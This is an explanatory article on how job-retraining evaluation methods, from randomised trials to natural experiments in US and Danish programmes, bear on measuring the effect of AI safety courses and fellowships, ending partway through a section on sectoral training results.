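# What rigorous evidence on job retraining implies for AI safety talent pipelines

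## What is an AI safety talent pipeline, and how can anyone tell whether training works?

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. The field is small, with a few thousand people by the estimate of BlueDot Impact, which runs free introductory courses. Many of them came in through a talent pipeline, the sequence of courses, bootcamps, fellowships and first jobs through which people enter a field. Governments have paid for job training on a much larger scale, and since the 1970s economists have developed ways to measure whether it helps. Those methods also apply to an AI safety fellowship, because in both cases the aim is to find out how many people hold a job that they would not have held without the training.

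Most technical work in the field resembles other machine-learning research. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* (Mikhail, 2026) estimates that more than 80% of full-time AI safety researchers do empirical work, which mostly means running experiments on transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. An empirical researcher might work on interpretability (finding out how a model's internals produce its behaviour), evaluations (tests of what a model can and will do) or control (safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get round them). Theoretical researchers do work that is closer to mathematics. Policy researchers study how governments and companies should govern advanced AI.

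### From a first course to a paid fellowship

In *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, Roman describes a pipeline that runs from first hearing about the risks, through a podcast, a book, a university group or a friend, to choosing a job. Training comes in the middle. Roman also marks "leaks" where people drop out. For example, some newcomers apply straight to a very selective fellowship, are rejected and stop applying. Roman acknowledges that several of the leaks are guesses.

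A typical first step is a course from BlueDot Impact, which puts people into online groups of about eight. They do some reading and then discuss it with a facilitator, over five days or five weeks. The first such course, in 2022, had 400 participants. The organisation trained 3,500 people in 2024, and its *About us* page now gives a total above 10,000.

Bootcamps come next. ML4Good runs short residential camps, with one track for technical people and another for those heading into policy, communications or operations. ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is longer and more demanding. Its participants work through coding exercises, often in pairs. They build and train their own language model, study reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), write tests for models, and spend the last week on a small research project. BlueDot, ML4Good and ARENA all run upskilling programmes,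 which are courses or bootcamps that focus on teaching skills rather than original research.

People start original research with part-time, mentored projects that fit around a job or a degree. Kairos runs the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which matches applicants with experienced researchers for three months of remote work. AI Safety Camp forms online teams around projects its organisers have selected in advance.

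The last step before a job is often a full-time fellowship. These programmes are selective and usually paid, and participants spend weeks or months on a project under a mentor. MATS, a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London, offered its summer 2026 fellows a 12-week programme with a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 of computing and free housing. According to MATS's *Summer 2026* page, fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also see a research manager weekly. They submit a research plan midway and present their results at the end, and the stronger fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding. LASR Labs, in London, focuses more on output. Its participants spend one week comparing possible projects, then 12 weeks writing a paper in a team of three or four. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives its fellows four months for an empirical project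 that fits the company's research priorities. The programme now has five workstreams, including machine learning systems and reinforcement learning, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, so an Anthropic fellow may not be working on AI safety.

| Programme | Time | Money | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact courses | 25–40 hours | Free | Over 10,000 people so far |
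| ML4Good, 2026 | 8 days, residential | Free; participants pay for travel | About 20 per camp |
| ARENA, autumn 2026 | 4–5 weeks, London | No stipend; travel, housing and food free | About 30 |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | 3 months, 5–20 hours a week | Unpaid | Over 130 projects (309 mentees on 80 projects in autumn 2025) |
| AI Safety Camp, early 2026 | 3 months, online | Optional $1,000 per team member (planned) | Over 150 people (planned) |
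| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks, full-time | $15,000, plus housing, meals and travel | 120 fellows |
| LASR Labs, early 2027 | 13 weeks, full-time | £15,000, plus food and flights | Teams of 3–4 |
| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 | 4 months, full-time | $3,850 a week, about $65,000 in all | 32 fellows in autumn 2025 |

The pay is rising. MATS advertises $19,200 for summer 2027.

Admission gets much harder towards the end of the pipeline. Mikhail estimates that someone who applies to three to five SPAR projects has about a 20% chance of a place, and puts the MATS acceptance rate for summer 2026 at about 5%. Anthropic chose its 32 fellows from more than 2,000 applications, an acceptance rate below 1.6%. Still, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete fellowships in 2026, which is a lot for such a small field.

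### Why a placement rate is not an effect

Programmes usually report their success as a placement rate, the share of participants who hold a relevant job afterwards, with no comparison group. For example, MATS reports that 75% of the alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. This figure shows where alumni work, but anyone deciding whether to fund the programme also needs to know how many of them would be working in the field if they had not taken part.

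Suppose a fellowship admits 100 people, and 80 of them hold AI safety jobs eighteen months after it ends. Of 100 comparable applicants whom the organisers turned away, 65 also hold AI safety jobs by then. The rejected applicants stand in for the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the fellows without the programme. The effect is therefore 80 − 65 = 15 percentage points. If the fellowship deterred nobody from entering the field, 65 of the fellows would have held AI safety jobs anyway, 15 hold them because of the fellowship, and 20 are doing something else.

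The difference between placement rate and effect matters a great deal for cost. The fellowship fills 1.25 places for each participant who ends up in an AI safety job (100 ÷ 80), but almost seven for each person it adds to the field (100 ÷ 15). The difference can also change how programmes rank. If 40 of 100 graduates of a less selective course get AI safety jobs, and only 10 of 100 comparable people would have done so without it, the course has half the fellowship's placement rate and twice its effect.

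The 65 is made up, but a high figure would not be surprising for a selective fellowship. Mikhail has heard that the median person who gets into a full-time fellowship already has a first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference, or something equivalent. People with that record have other options. They can also reapply, which MATS encourages, and MATS routinely accepts people who have applied many times. ARENA puts its course materials online, so applicants it rejects can study much of the same content at home. Mikhail thinks the median person takes a year or more to move into the field, so 18 months gives many rejected applicants time to enter it another way.

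Placement rates also overlap. ARENA lists MATS and LASR Labs among the places its alumni go. Someone who takes a BlueDot course, then ARENA, a SPAR project and MATS before getting a job can be counted in four programs' placement rates, though the field has gained only one researcher.

Even a properly measured effect can fade, so an evaluation should say when it was measured. Suppose that three years on, the turned-away applicants in the example have caught up, so that 80 out of 100 in each group hold AI safety jobs. The fellowship would then have helped people get those jobs sooner without increasing the number who held them three years on. Economists use the term persistence for whether a programme's effect is still there years later. The result also depends on what counts as a job. Roman describes people who go from one fellowship to the next without taking a permanent post, and an evaluator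 has to decide beforehand whether a second fellowship counts as a success.

All of this arithmetic leans on the word "comparable". Fellowships try to pick the strongest applicants, and strong applicants do better with or without help. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, set out the standard way to think about the problem, which goes back to the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin. Each person has two potential outcomes, one with the programme and one without it, and the effect on that person is the difference. Only one of the two ever happens. Suppose that the 100 fellows, being a little stronger than the people turned away, would have filled 72 AI safety jobs unaided. The observed gap then splits in two:

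(80 − 65) = (80 − 72) + (72 − 65) = 8 + 7

The fellowship produced eight of the 15 points, and selection produced the other seven. Evaluators can't look up the 72, so they need a way to choose a comparison group that brings selection's share to zero or close to zero.

### Ways to find a fair comparison

The most dependable way to tell whether training works is a randomised trial, in which chance decides which eligible applicants get an offer. Suppose 200 applicants qualify for 100 places, and 130 of them would find AI safety jobs without the training. A lottery would put about half of those 130 people, or 65, in each group. Chance will still make the groups differ a little, but neither will be systematically more talented, motivated or well connected. The lottery also prevents systematic differences in traits that nobody measured.

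Some people with an offer will not take it up. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in average outcomes between everyone who got an offer and everyone who did not, whether or not they attended. If 77 of the 100 people with offers later hold AI safety jobs, against 65 of the 100 without, the effect is 77 − 65 = 12 percentage points. Evaluators include people who declined because dropping them would bring back the selection bias that the lottery removed. For example, someone may turn down a fellowship because a laboratory has just hired them, and evaluators have no way to identify and drop their counterpart in the group without offers.

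Estimating the average effect on attendees takes one more step. If 80 of the 100 people with offers attended, nobody without an offer did, and an offer changed nothing for those who declined it, the effect is 12 ÷ 0.80 = 15 points. If 20 people in the group without offers later attended too, the lottery raised attendance by only 60 points, so the same 12 points imply an average effect of 12 ÷ 0.60 = 20 points on the people whose attendance it changed. No formula corrects for people who lose the lottery for one fellowship and join another. The trial then measures how much better the first fellowship is than the next-best option. Funders often want to know this difference, but it can be much smaller than the effect of attending a fellowship rather than none.

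When nobody is willing to run a lottery, economists look for a quasi-experiment, a study that finds a fair comparison group through a rule or accident instead of deliberate randomisation. One kind, regression discontinuity, uses an admission cutoff. If a programme scores its applicants and admits everyone with 70 or more, the applicants who scored 69 and 71 are nearly alike, so the programme probably caused any sudden jump in later career outcomes at the cutoff. Applicants just below the cutoff are called near-miss applicants. For the method to work, staff must follow the cutoff, and it must not determine anything besides admission. The result applies only to applicants near the cutoff, not to someone who scored 95.

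Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in a comparison group's outcomes from the change in participants' outcomes over the same period. The two groups may start at different levels, but the method assumes that their outcomes would have moved in parallel without the programme, an assumption that fails in a predictable way for job training.

### Ashenfelter's dip

In 1978 the economist Orley Ashenfelter pointed out that trainees' earnings fall sharply just before they enrol, a pattern now called Ashenfelter's dip. Early evaluators had often counted a programme as a success if its trainees' earnings afterwards grew faster than those of workers in general. *Methods Used to Evaluate Employment and Training Programs in the Past* explains that people who have just lost a job are likely to see their earnings rise more than the average worker's even without help, so before-and-after measures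 tend to make programmes look more effective than they are.

An invented example shows how wrong these estimates can be. A welder who normally earns $30,000 loses her job and makes $18,000 that year. She takes a course, and the next year she is back at $30,000 in a job she would have found anyway, so the course's true effect is zero. The before-and-after comparison puts it at $12,000. Difference-in-differences hardly helps. If a steadily employed neighbour went from $30,000 to $31,000, the estimate is $12,000 − $1,000 = $11,000. If the evaluator instead starts from the year before the layoff, the same method gives minus $1,000. Economists have also met this problem in real data. The failure of both kinds of estimate prompted James Heckman and Jeffrey Smith's *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation*, which used a large job-training experiment to trace what participants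 would have earned without the programme.

Before-and-after comparisons may be even more misleading for AI safety training. Hardly anyone has an AI safety job when they start an introductory course, so the comparison starts near zero and counts every later job as a gain. People also apply when they have already decided to change direction. Some have saved money, read the literature and begun writing to potential employers. Some of these applicants would probably enter the field within months even if they were rejected.

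### LaLonde's test of the alternatives

Economists in the 1980s had statistical methods that were supposed to correct for such differences without a lottery. In *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, LaLonde (1986) tested these methods against the results of a randomised experiment, the National Supported Work programme. The programme offered up to a year of closely supervised training to people with very poor job prospects, including women on welfare and men who had left school early, used drugs or been in prison. It chose participants at random, so comparing their earnings with those of the people not chosen gave a trustworthy benchmark. Training raised 1978 earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women.

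LaLonde then set aside the trial's control group and estimated the effect as an evaluator without a trial would have. He took comparison groups from two national surveys, tried to make them resemble the trainees, and ran the standard adjustments, including difference-in-differences. As Imbens and Xu recount, many estimates were large and negative, as if the training had badly hurt people, and they varied widely with the method and comparison group. The usual statistical checks did little to distinguish the good estimates from the bad, so an evaluator without a trial could have reported almost any of them in good faith.

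Much of the trouble was that the men in the surveys differed too much from the men in the trial for simple adjustments to make the groups comparable. The men in the trial were about 25 years old on average and had earned about $3,000 in 1975. The men in the two surveys were 33 and 35 on average, had earned about $14,000 and $19,000, and were far more likely to be married and to have finished school.

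Later work has been more favourable to methods without randomisation. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba took the men in LaLonde's data who had an extra year of earnings on record, and compared trainees only with survey members who resembled them. Their estimates came close to the trial's estimate of $1,794 for that subset. Imbens and Xu, looking back over four decades, conclude that such methods can sometimes reproduce a trial's result. The first of two checks they stress is overlap, which means that the comparison group must contain people like the participants. They found that a range of modern methods gave similar estimates on LaLonde's data once there was overlap.

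Their second check is a placebo test, because different methods can agree on a wrong estimate. The evaluator runs the same analysis on an outcome that the programme cannot have affected, such as earnings before it began. An apparent effect there suggests that the groups differed from the start. LaLonde's survey comparisons generally fail this test, even with modern methods.

A fellowship that compared its alumni with machine-learning graduates in general would repeat the survey mistake, since most of those graduates never wanted an AI safety job. Rejected applicants are a better comparison group because they at least wanted the same thing at the same time. The fellowship can also run a placebo test by comparing how many papers people in each group had published before applying. If the admitted group was already well ahead, part of any later gap in jobs comes from differences that existed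 before the fellowship began.

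## What has government retraining done for jobs and earnings?

Government retraining in the United States has mostly raised earnings a little or not at all, and several of the gains faded within a few years. But some training has done much better, and researchers disagree about why.

### The national trials

The National JTPA Study was the biggest of the early lotteries. Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, local agencies gave poor adults and young people a mix of classroom training, on-the-job training and help finding work. From 1987, 16 of these agencies randomly chose which of about 20,000 eligible applicants could enrol. In 1997 Howard Bloom and colleagues reported that, over 30 months, an offer of a place had raised average earnings by about $1,200 (roughly 10%) for adult women and about $1,000 (roughly 5%) for adult men. The trial detected no gain for young people who had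 left school. About a third of the women with an offer never enrolled, so the gain per woman who enrolled was closer to $1,800.

Jacobs (2025), in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*, writes that JTPA participants saw no statistically significant improvement in employment or earnings, which understates the adult results. His claim that the gains were short-lived is better supported. The government's audit office followed the same people's earnings and found that the difference between the treatment and control groups was no longer statistically significant after five years.

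The Workforce Investment Act (WIA) replaced JTPA in 1998, and its trial came closer to isolating what training adds. Evaluators in 28 local areas assigned job seekers to three groups by lottery. The first could use basic services such as job listings, the second could also get one-to-one help from staff, and the third could get all of this plus funding for a course. According to Jacobs, the one-to-one help raised employment and earnings, but access to training funds had no positive effect in the 30 months after enrolment.

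He reasonably calls the evidence on training inconclusive. Many people without WIA funding paid for a course in some other way, so the groups differed less in their training than in their funding. Thirty months is also a short time to finish a course, find a job and make up the lost pay.

Job Corps is more intensive than either programme. It takes disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24, most of whom live at a training centre, and lasts about eight months on average. Peter Schochet, John Burghardt and Sheena McConnell reported in 2008 on a nationwide lottery with a sample of 15,400. In the fourth year after the lottery, participants earned about 12% more than they would have without Job Corps. Tax records covering nine years showed that this gain later disappeared, except among people who had been 20 to 24 when they applied. Schochet later extended the tax data to 2015, two decades after the lottery,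 and found that this older group was still about four percentage points more likely to be working.

### Two opposite answers on Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) is for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. It pays for training, usually two years or less, and extends unemployment benefits while people attend. Officials decide who qualifies, so researchers had to find a comparison group. Two careful studies reached opposite conclusions.

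Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012), in *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, worked with samples from 26 states. They matched TAA participants with other manufacturing workers from the same local areas who had claimed unemployment benefits in the same period of 2005 and 2006, and followed both groups for four years. TAA clearly got people into training:

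| Over four years | TAA participants | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Had some training | 66% | 27% |
| Average time in education or training | 49 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Gained a credential or degree | 51% | 21% |
| Weeks worked in the fourth year | 33 | 35 |

Even so, TAA participants earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group in the fourth year. Bad timing may explain part of the gap, since many trainees finished their courses during the recession that began in late 2007, whereas most of the comparison group had gone back to work before it.

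The result also depends on the comparison group. Ordinary benefit claimants include people who found a new job within weeks and would not have needed TAA. When Schochet and colleagues limited the comparison group to claimants who had run out of benefits, TAA appeared to raise employment at the end of the four years but not change earnings. They treat this as an upper bound, because TAA may affect whether someone uses up their benefits.

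*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) compares workers whose TAA petitions went to different investigators. When a group of laid-off workers petitions for TAA, a Department of Labor investigator decides whether imports or offshoring caused the layoffs. Some investigators approve more petitions than others, so two groups from the same industry can have different chances of approval depending on who handles their cases. Having an investigator whose approval rate was 10 percentage points higher raised a worker's chance of approval by about six points.

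Hyman followed about 300,000 displaced workers in census records. Those who got TAA because of a lenient investigator gave up roughly $10,000 in income while training, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. In a placebo test, the groups' earnings did not differ in the ten years before the decision.

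Selection explains the disagreement between the two studies better than length of follow-up does. TAA workers come from firms that lost out to imports, and the comparison workers in the matched study did not qualify for TAA, so they may have had better prospects from the start. Hyman's own data had the same problem, and an ordinary regression that ignored the investigators made TAA appear to lower earnings by $964 a year. Length of follow-up can't explain the disagreement because Hyman's gains were largest soon after training, when Schochet's team was finding losses.

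The direction of Hyman's result is more certain than its size. His average estimate for years two to ten is $10,256 a year, which would add up to about $92,000. Even after subtracting the income people gave up, that is well above his cumulative figure of $50,000. He also had no records of who attended a course, so he measured the effect of approval for the whole package of training and income support. The estimate applies to borderline petitions, those on which investigators might disagree. Hyman estimates an annual return of between zero and 9.1% on what the government spent and trainees gave up.

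TAA raised trainees' earnings for several years, but by the tenth year the two groups had the same annual earnings. Hyman thinks the trainees' new skills went out of date. He notes that TAA did not raise formal education, that most of the courses were short vocational ones, and that the gains faded only in states where training was short. The pattern would look much the same if the untrained workers had slowly found equally good jobs, as in the earlier example of rejected fellows who catch up.

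### Training pays late, job-search help pays early

Someone on a full-time course is not looking for work, so trainees fall behind while they attend. Economists call this lock-in. It explains why TAA participants did so badly in their first two years, and why measuring results early can make a good course look harmful.

Card, Kluve and Weber (2015), in *What Works?*, brought together 857 estimates from 207 evaluations around the world, about half of them of training. The other programmes included help with job search, subsidies to private employers and temporary public jobs. Among the studies that measured employment, typical effects grew with time:

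- 1 to 3 percentage points in the first year after the programme ended
- 3 to 5 points one to two years after
- 5 to 12 points beyond two years

For scale, American men with a two- or three-year college degree are about 10 percentage points more likely to work than men who stopped at high school.

Training accounts for much of this growth. Job-search help had similar effects early and late, and public jobs had little effect at any point or made things worse. Card and colleagues also found that randomised trials and other designs gave similar effects on average. That is reassuring after LaLonde's results, although the average can be right even when some individual studies overestimate effects and others underestimate them.

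There are two reasons to be careful with the rising pattern. Only 16% of the estimates are for effects more than two years after a programme ends, so the long-run figures come partly from different programmes than the short-run ones. Counting from the end of the programme also leaves out the work people missed while they attended. The pattern is compatible with the fading that Hyman found, because the longest horizon in the meta-analysis is about three years, and training can have a larger effect in year three than in year one and still have no effect in year ten.

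AI safety fellowships also have a lock-in period. An evaluator who counted permanent jobs six months after a MATS cohort began would find some fellows still on funded extensions, while rejected applicants might already have permanent jobs.

The best recent evidence on job-search help comes from Rhode Island. *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment* (Li, Pearson-Merkowitz and Yokum, 2026) reports a trial with 23,549 people who had just claimed unemployment benefits. Nearly every Wednesday from February 2022 to September 2023, the state chose about 150 new claimants at random (135 in the later months). A letter told them to arrange a meeting with a job coach within 18 days or risk losing their benefits. The coach, usually on a video call, checked that they were eligible, went over their skills and CV, and helped them plan a search.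 At a second meeting, they handed in a record of 30 days of job hunting.

Selection for the programme cut time on benefits by two weeks, from an average of 17.3 weeks. It raised the share of people back in work by 1.5 percentage points and annual wages by $1,153, or 3.5% (plausible range $166 to $2,141). Most of the effect on jobs and wages appeared by the second full quarter, and it remained after five. The state saved $2.64 in benefits for each dollar it spent. Li and colleagues point out that two extra weeks of work at the average wage would be worth $1,265, so the wage gain may come from people returning to work sooner rather than finding better jobs.

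Almost a third of the people selected never attended the meeting, and some of them reported a date for returning to work instead. Part of the effect may therefore come from the letter and its threat to withhold benefits. A fellowship has no benefits to withhold, so that part would not carry over.

The trial also shows how easily an evaluator can get a misleading estimate from a sound lottery. The state chose roughly the same number of people each week, however many had applied, so claimants were more likely to be selected in weeks with fewer applicants. Claimants in those weeks also tended to earn less afterwards. Pooling all the weeks therefore overrepresented lower earners in the selected group and reduced the estimated wage gain from $1,153 to $29. Li and colleagues instead compared people within each week and then averaged the results, as they had committed to do in advance. A fellowship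 that drew lots for a fixed number of places per round would need the same correction if the number of applicants varied between rounds.

### Does retraining help people whose jobs AI could do?

The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) replaced WIA in 2014, and two recent papers use its records to study workers whose jobs machines might take over. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, scored occupations by how well machine learning could do their tasks. They matched each of 108,215 periods of training between 2012 and 2023 to a similar person who had received only job-search help, had left the programme in the same year, and had come from the same broad occupational group with similar exposure to AI.

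Trainees from the more exposed occupations, such as cashiers and office clerks, earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained more. People who trained for highly exposed jobs gained less, about $1,040 a quarter. In later versions of the paper, with data to 2024, the gain for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024, or from $900 to $2,900 in another revision. Hyman and colleagues attribute most of the rise to people moving into less exposed work.

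These effects are large for this field, but the design leaves room for doubt. Caseworkers decide who may train. The economists see this as adding an element of chance, but caseworkers might also favour the people who seem most likely to finish. Trainees and their matches had similar earnings beforehand, even though the matching ignored past earnings. The comparison therefore passes that placebo test, but the test can't show that the two groups were equally motivated.

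The main sample also includes only people with earnings in all six quarters that the researchers observed, although dropping that rule barely changed the result. A bigger limitation is that those quarters are the three before the programme and the three after it, so the estimate leaves out earnings lost during training and can't show whether the gains last. Karen Ni, one of the economists, told the Harvard Gazette that the people in the sample mostly had low incomes and had lost their jobs for various reasons. She would not conclude from the study that everyone should retrain.

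Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, reach a gloomier conclusion from about 23 million WIOA records. They built an index that runs from −1 to 1, where zero means no change. Half of it reflects the change in a person's wages and half the change in how routine their work is, because earlier waves of computers took over routine tasks. The median score was 0.01 and the mean was 0.05. About 45% of participants returned to the same industry and 27% to the same occupation.

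This is better evidence about job-search help than about training, because fewer than 5% of the records involve any formal training. Among people who did train, 76% saw their real earnings rise, while only 39% moved to work with fewer routine mental tasks and 29% to work with fewer routine manual ones. The index has no comparison group, and trainees had been earning about half as much as other participants before training. Some of the rise in earnings is probably recovery from a temporary drop before training, known as Ashenfelter's dip. Jacobs and Canedy make this point and decline to draw causal conclusions. They found the best results among apprentices, including in a supplementary matched comparison, but think unmeasured differences between people could explain that too.

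The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest because they measure different outcomes. Hyman and colleagues estimated how much more trainees earned than similar people who did not train, while Jacobs and Canedy mostly examined whether people who used the system moved into a different kind of work. A customer service agent who took a course and returned to customer service at higher pay would count as a success in the first paper but as little or no change in the second.

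### The case for scepticism, and the Danish exception

Jacobs is the most persistent sceptic in this literature. In *AI & the Retraining Challenge*, an essay that the Windfall Trust republished, he argues that American programmes have rarely helped much and that the starting assumption should be that they won't help much with AI either. He says that people with children to look after or no savings struggle to finish a course, that training providers have to guess which jobs will exist in a few years, and that there may not be enough good jobs to go round. A Miami Herald columnist also quotes Molly Kinder, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, as calling retraining "one of the worst-performing categories of labor market intervention".

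The record is weaker evidence against training in general than the sceptics' tone implies. Their case relies on the JTPA and WIA trials and the matched TAA study, but the adult JTPA results and Hyman's later work both point to some benefit. Jacobs himself makes an exception for private programmes that train people for a particular sector, and calls their results overwhelmingly positive. The public system also buys little training. By Jacobs's figures, WIOA's two main adult streams spend about $500 million a year on some 200,000 training vouchers, or about $2,500 each.

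In *Changing Tracks*, Humlum, Munch and Plato (2023) studied manual workers in Denmark who had suffered lasting injuries at work. The injuries cut their earnings by about 40%, and the loss persisted. Within ten years about 13% of the injured had enrolled in a degree, nearly always a bachelor's programme lasting up to four years. Tuition was free, and the state supported them while they studied.

Injured workers who enrolled in a degree probably differed in other ways from those who did not. The economists therefore compared injured workers whose vocational qualifications gave them direct entry to a related degree with injured workers whose qualifications did not. In Denmark, a carpenter can go straight into a degree in construction architecture, while a landscape gardener with a similar amount of training would first have to complete high school.

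The two groups had similar school grades, family backgrounds and earnings before the accident. They also had similar outcomes after temporary injuries, which do not lead people to retrain. Workers over 50 rarely go back to study, and access made no difference to how they did after an accident. If carpenters were simply more employable than gardeners, the gap should have appeared in those cases too.

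Injured workers who took a degree because they had access to one moved into full-time work and earned 25% more than before the accident. Similar workers without access ended up on disability benefits. Humlum and colleagues calculate that government spending on retraining injured workers pays for itself four times over.

### Length, content or participants?

The obvious difference between a Danish degree and an American voucher is length. Hyman's finding that gains faded only where training was short also suggests that length matters. Card and colleagues' survey could not test this because, as Humlum and colleagues point out, none of its 200-odd studies looked at degrees. But none of these studies randomly assigned people to longer or shorter courses, and states that fund long courses may differ in other ways. TAA participants averaged 49 weeks of education and training and still trailed their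 comparison group, while in Rhode Island a couple of meetings produced a small gain that lasted more than a year.

The evidence that the content of training matters is somewhat better. Only 37% of the TAA participants who trained for an occupation were working in it at the end of the study. The share was above half for transport, production and skilled healthcare jobs, and about a third for office work. Many WIOA trainees prepare for jobs such as nursing assistant, which are easy to find but pay less than $25,000 a year. In Denmark, a degree helped injured workers only if it led to less physical work than they had done before. The workers also tended to choose subjects that built on their experience. For example, a carpenter might train as a construction architect.

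The Danish effect is probably so large mostly because of who was retrained. The injured workers would otherwise have earned almost nothing, so nearly all their pay from a full-time job was a gain. A laid-off American factory worker usually finds another job without help. The comparison group in the TAA study worked 35 weeks of the fourth year, even in the middle of a recession, which left much less for training to improve. Card and colleagues likewise found larger effects for the long-term unemployed than for people newly on benefits.

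Results also vary by age, but not in a consistent direction. Job Corps had lasting effects only on its oldest participants, who were in their early twenties. Younger TAA participants caught up with their comparison group within four years, but older ones did not. About half of injured Danes aged 20 to 25 went on to higher education, compared with 6% of those in their forties. Humlum and colleagues estimate that retraining would pay for itself for about a third of the older group, so low enrolment doesn't mean that older people have little to gain.

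Likewise, an AI safety fellowship can add the most when its applicants would not otherwise have entered the field. Training an experienced engineer who has never met anyone in the field could therefore add more than training a doctoral student who already publishes on interpretability, even if the student goes on to write better papers.

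## Why have some sector-focused programmes raised earnings for years?

Jacobs exempts private programmes that train people for a particular sector from his scepticism, and randomised trials give him good grounds to do so. This approach, called sectoral training, prepares people for jobs in one industry with known vacancies. The programmes are run with employers and usually include screening and support. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed four groups of trials and found that these programmes raised earnings by 12% to 34%. In trials with longer follow-up, the gains were still there after five to eleven years.

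Other organisations have found this success hard to copy. In the 2010s the US government paid for ten evaluations of broadly similar training, and only one programme, Year Up, raised earnings. Year Up is also among the successes that Katz and colleagues reviewed, so the best result in both sets of trials comes from the same programme.

### How a sectoral programme works

Programme staff first find out which jobs local employers need to fill, then choose ones with good starting pay and room for promotion. Per Scholas, a nonprofit that began in the Bronx in New York, chose information technology. It trains people for jobs such as help desk technician, and the firms that hire them help shape the course.

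Next, staff screen applicants. Programmes typically ask for basic reading and maths, and some also want a high-school diploma or a clean drug test. Applicants have to turn up to interviews and information sessions, which probably puts off the less motivated. Per Scholas also screens out people at the top. According to Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025), staff look for people who can finish the course and succeed in IT, but not for people so well qualified that they could easily find a job without it. (Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic funder, paid for the long follow-ups of Per Scholas.)

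At Per Scholas, the technical training lasts 15 weeks and leads to a certificate that employers across the industry recognise. Trainees also practise interviews and learn to manage their time. Programmes can add counselling, social workers, a weekly stipend, or help with childcare and transport, according to J-PAL's *Sectoral Employment Programs as a Path to Quality Jobs*, a review from a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. Staff then refer graduates to employers they know. After a graduate starts work, staff keep in touch with the graduate and the employer to sort out problems and help the graduate move up.

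Programmes range in length from weeks to years. The Wisconsin Regional Training Partnership, an association of employers and unions in Milwaukee, runs courses of two to eight weeks in response to employers' requests. Project QUEST, in San Antonio, supports people through one to three years of community college, mostly to qualify for health care jobs such as nursing.

### The four groups of trials

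In each trial, applicants had to pass the screening before entering the lottery, and people in the control group could still take other courses. All the results below are intention-to-treat effects.

| Trial | People | Cost per person | Working in the target field (offered a place / not offered) | Earnings effect in year 2 | Latest earnings effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study | 1,014 | – | – | +29% | Follow-up ended after year 2 |
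| WorkAdvance | 2,564 | $4,500–$7,500 | 45% / 21% | +14% | +12% in year 6 |
| Project QUEST | 410 | $10,500, plus colleges' own costs | 43% / 31% | Slightly negative | +15% in year 11 |
| Year Up | 2,544 | $28,300 | 46% / 18% | +39% | +30% in year 7 |

The WorkAdvance costs are net of the cost of similar services for the control group. The shares of people working in the target field come from surveys taken about two years after the lottery, except for Project QUEST's, which was taken after six years.

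The Sectoral Employment Impact Study began in 2003 with three established programmes: Per Scholas, the Wisconsin partnership, and a Boston charity that trained people for medical office work. All three raised earnings in the second year, by between 27% and 35%. At Per Scholas, people offered a place earned $19,343 that year, against $14,680 in the control group. Over both years together, the gain at Per Scholas was about 15% and not statistically significant, because trainees earned so little during the course. These figures are self-reported, and the study followed people for only two years.

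WorkAdvance tested whether other organisations could get similar results. MDRC, the research organisation that evaluated it, says its design drew heavily on the earlier study. Four providers followed the same model between 2011 and 2013. The average effect on earnings was smaller than in the earlier study, but it lasted, at 12% in both the third and the sixth year.

Project QUEST took the longest to raise earnings. People given a place earned a little less than the control group for the first two years, while most were still in college. Their earnings gain became statistically significant only in the fourth year and reached 21% in the sixth.

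Year Up takes people aged 18 to 24 who have finished high school but are neither studying nor working full-time. They spend six months in class and six months as interns, often at large companies. According to Arnold Ventures, employers cover 59% of the cost by paying Year Up for its interns. After 18 months, the programme had raised the share of people working for at least $15 an hour from 15% to 46%.

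In an earlier, much smaller trial of Year Up, the organisers let the 41 people in the control group reapply after ten months, and about 30% of them took part in the second and third years. The estimated gain fell from 64% in the second year to 12% in the fourth, but because some of the control group had also taken part in the programme, nobody can say how much of the fall was real. An AI safety fellowship that ran a lottery and then encouraged those who lost to reapply would have the same problem.

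### How long do the gains last?

Per Scholas has one of the longest records, because MDRC has now followed its WorkAdvance applicants for ten years. The 2025 results are less rosy than the earlier ones:

| Year after the lottery | Offered Per Scholas | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $40,928 | $35,806 | $5,123 (14%) |
| 8 | $41,039 | $35,573 | $5,466 (15%) |
| 9 | $41,561 | $39,075 | $2,486 (6%) |
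| 10 | $44,765 | $42,794 | $1,971 (5%) |

The last two differences are not statistically significant. The gap narrowed because the control group's earnings rose by about $7,200 between years eight and ten, roughly twice as much as the programme group's. This looks like the catching-up that Hyman found among workers on Trade Adjustment Assistance.

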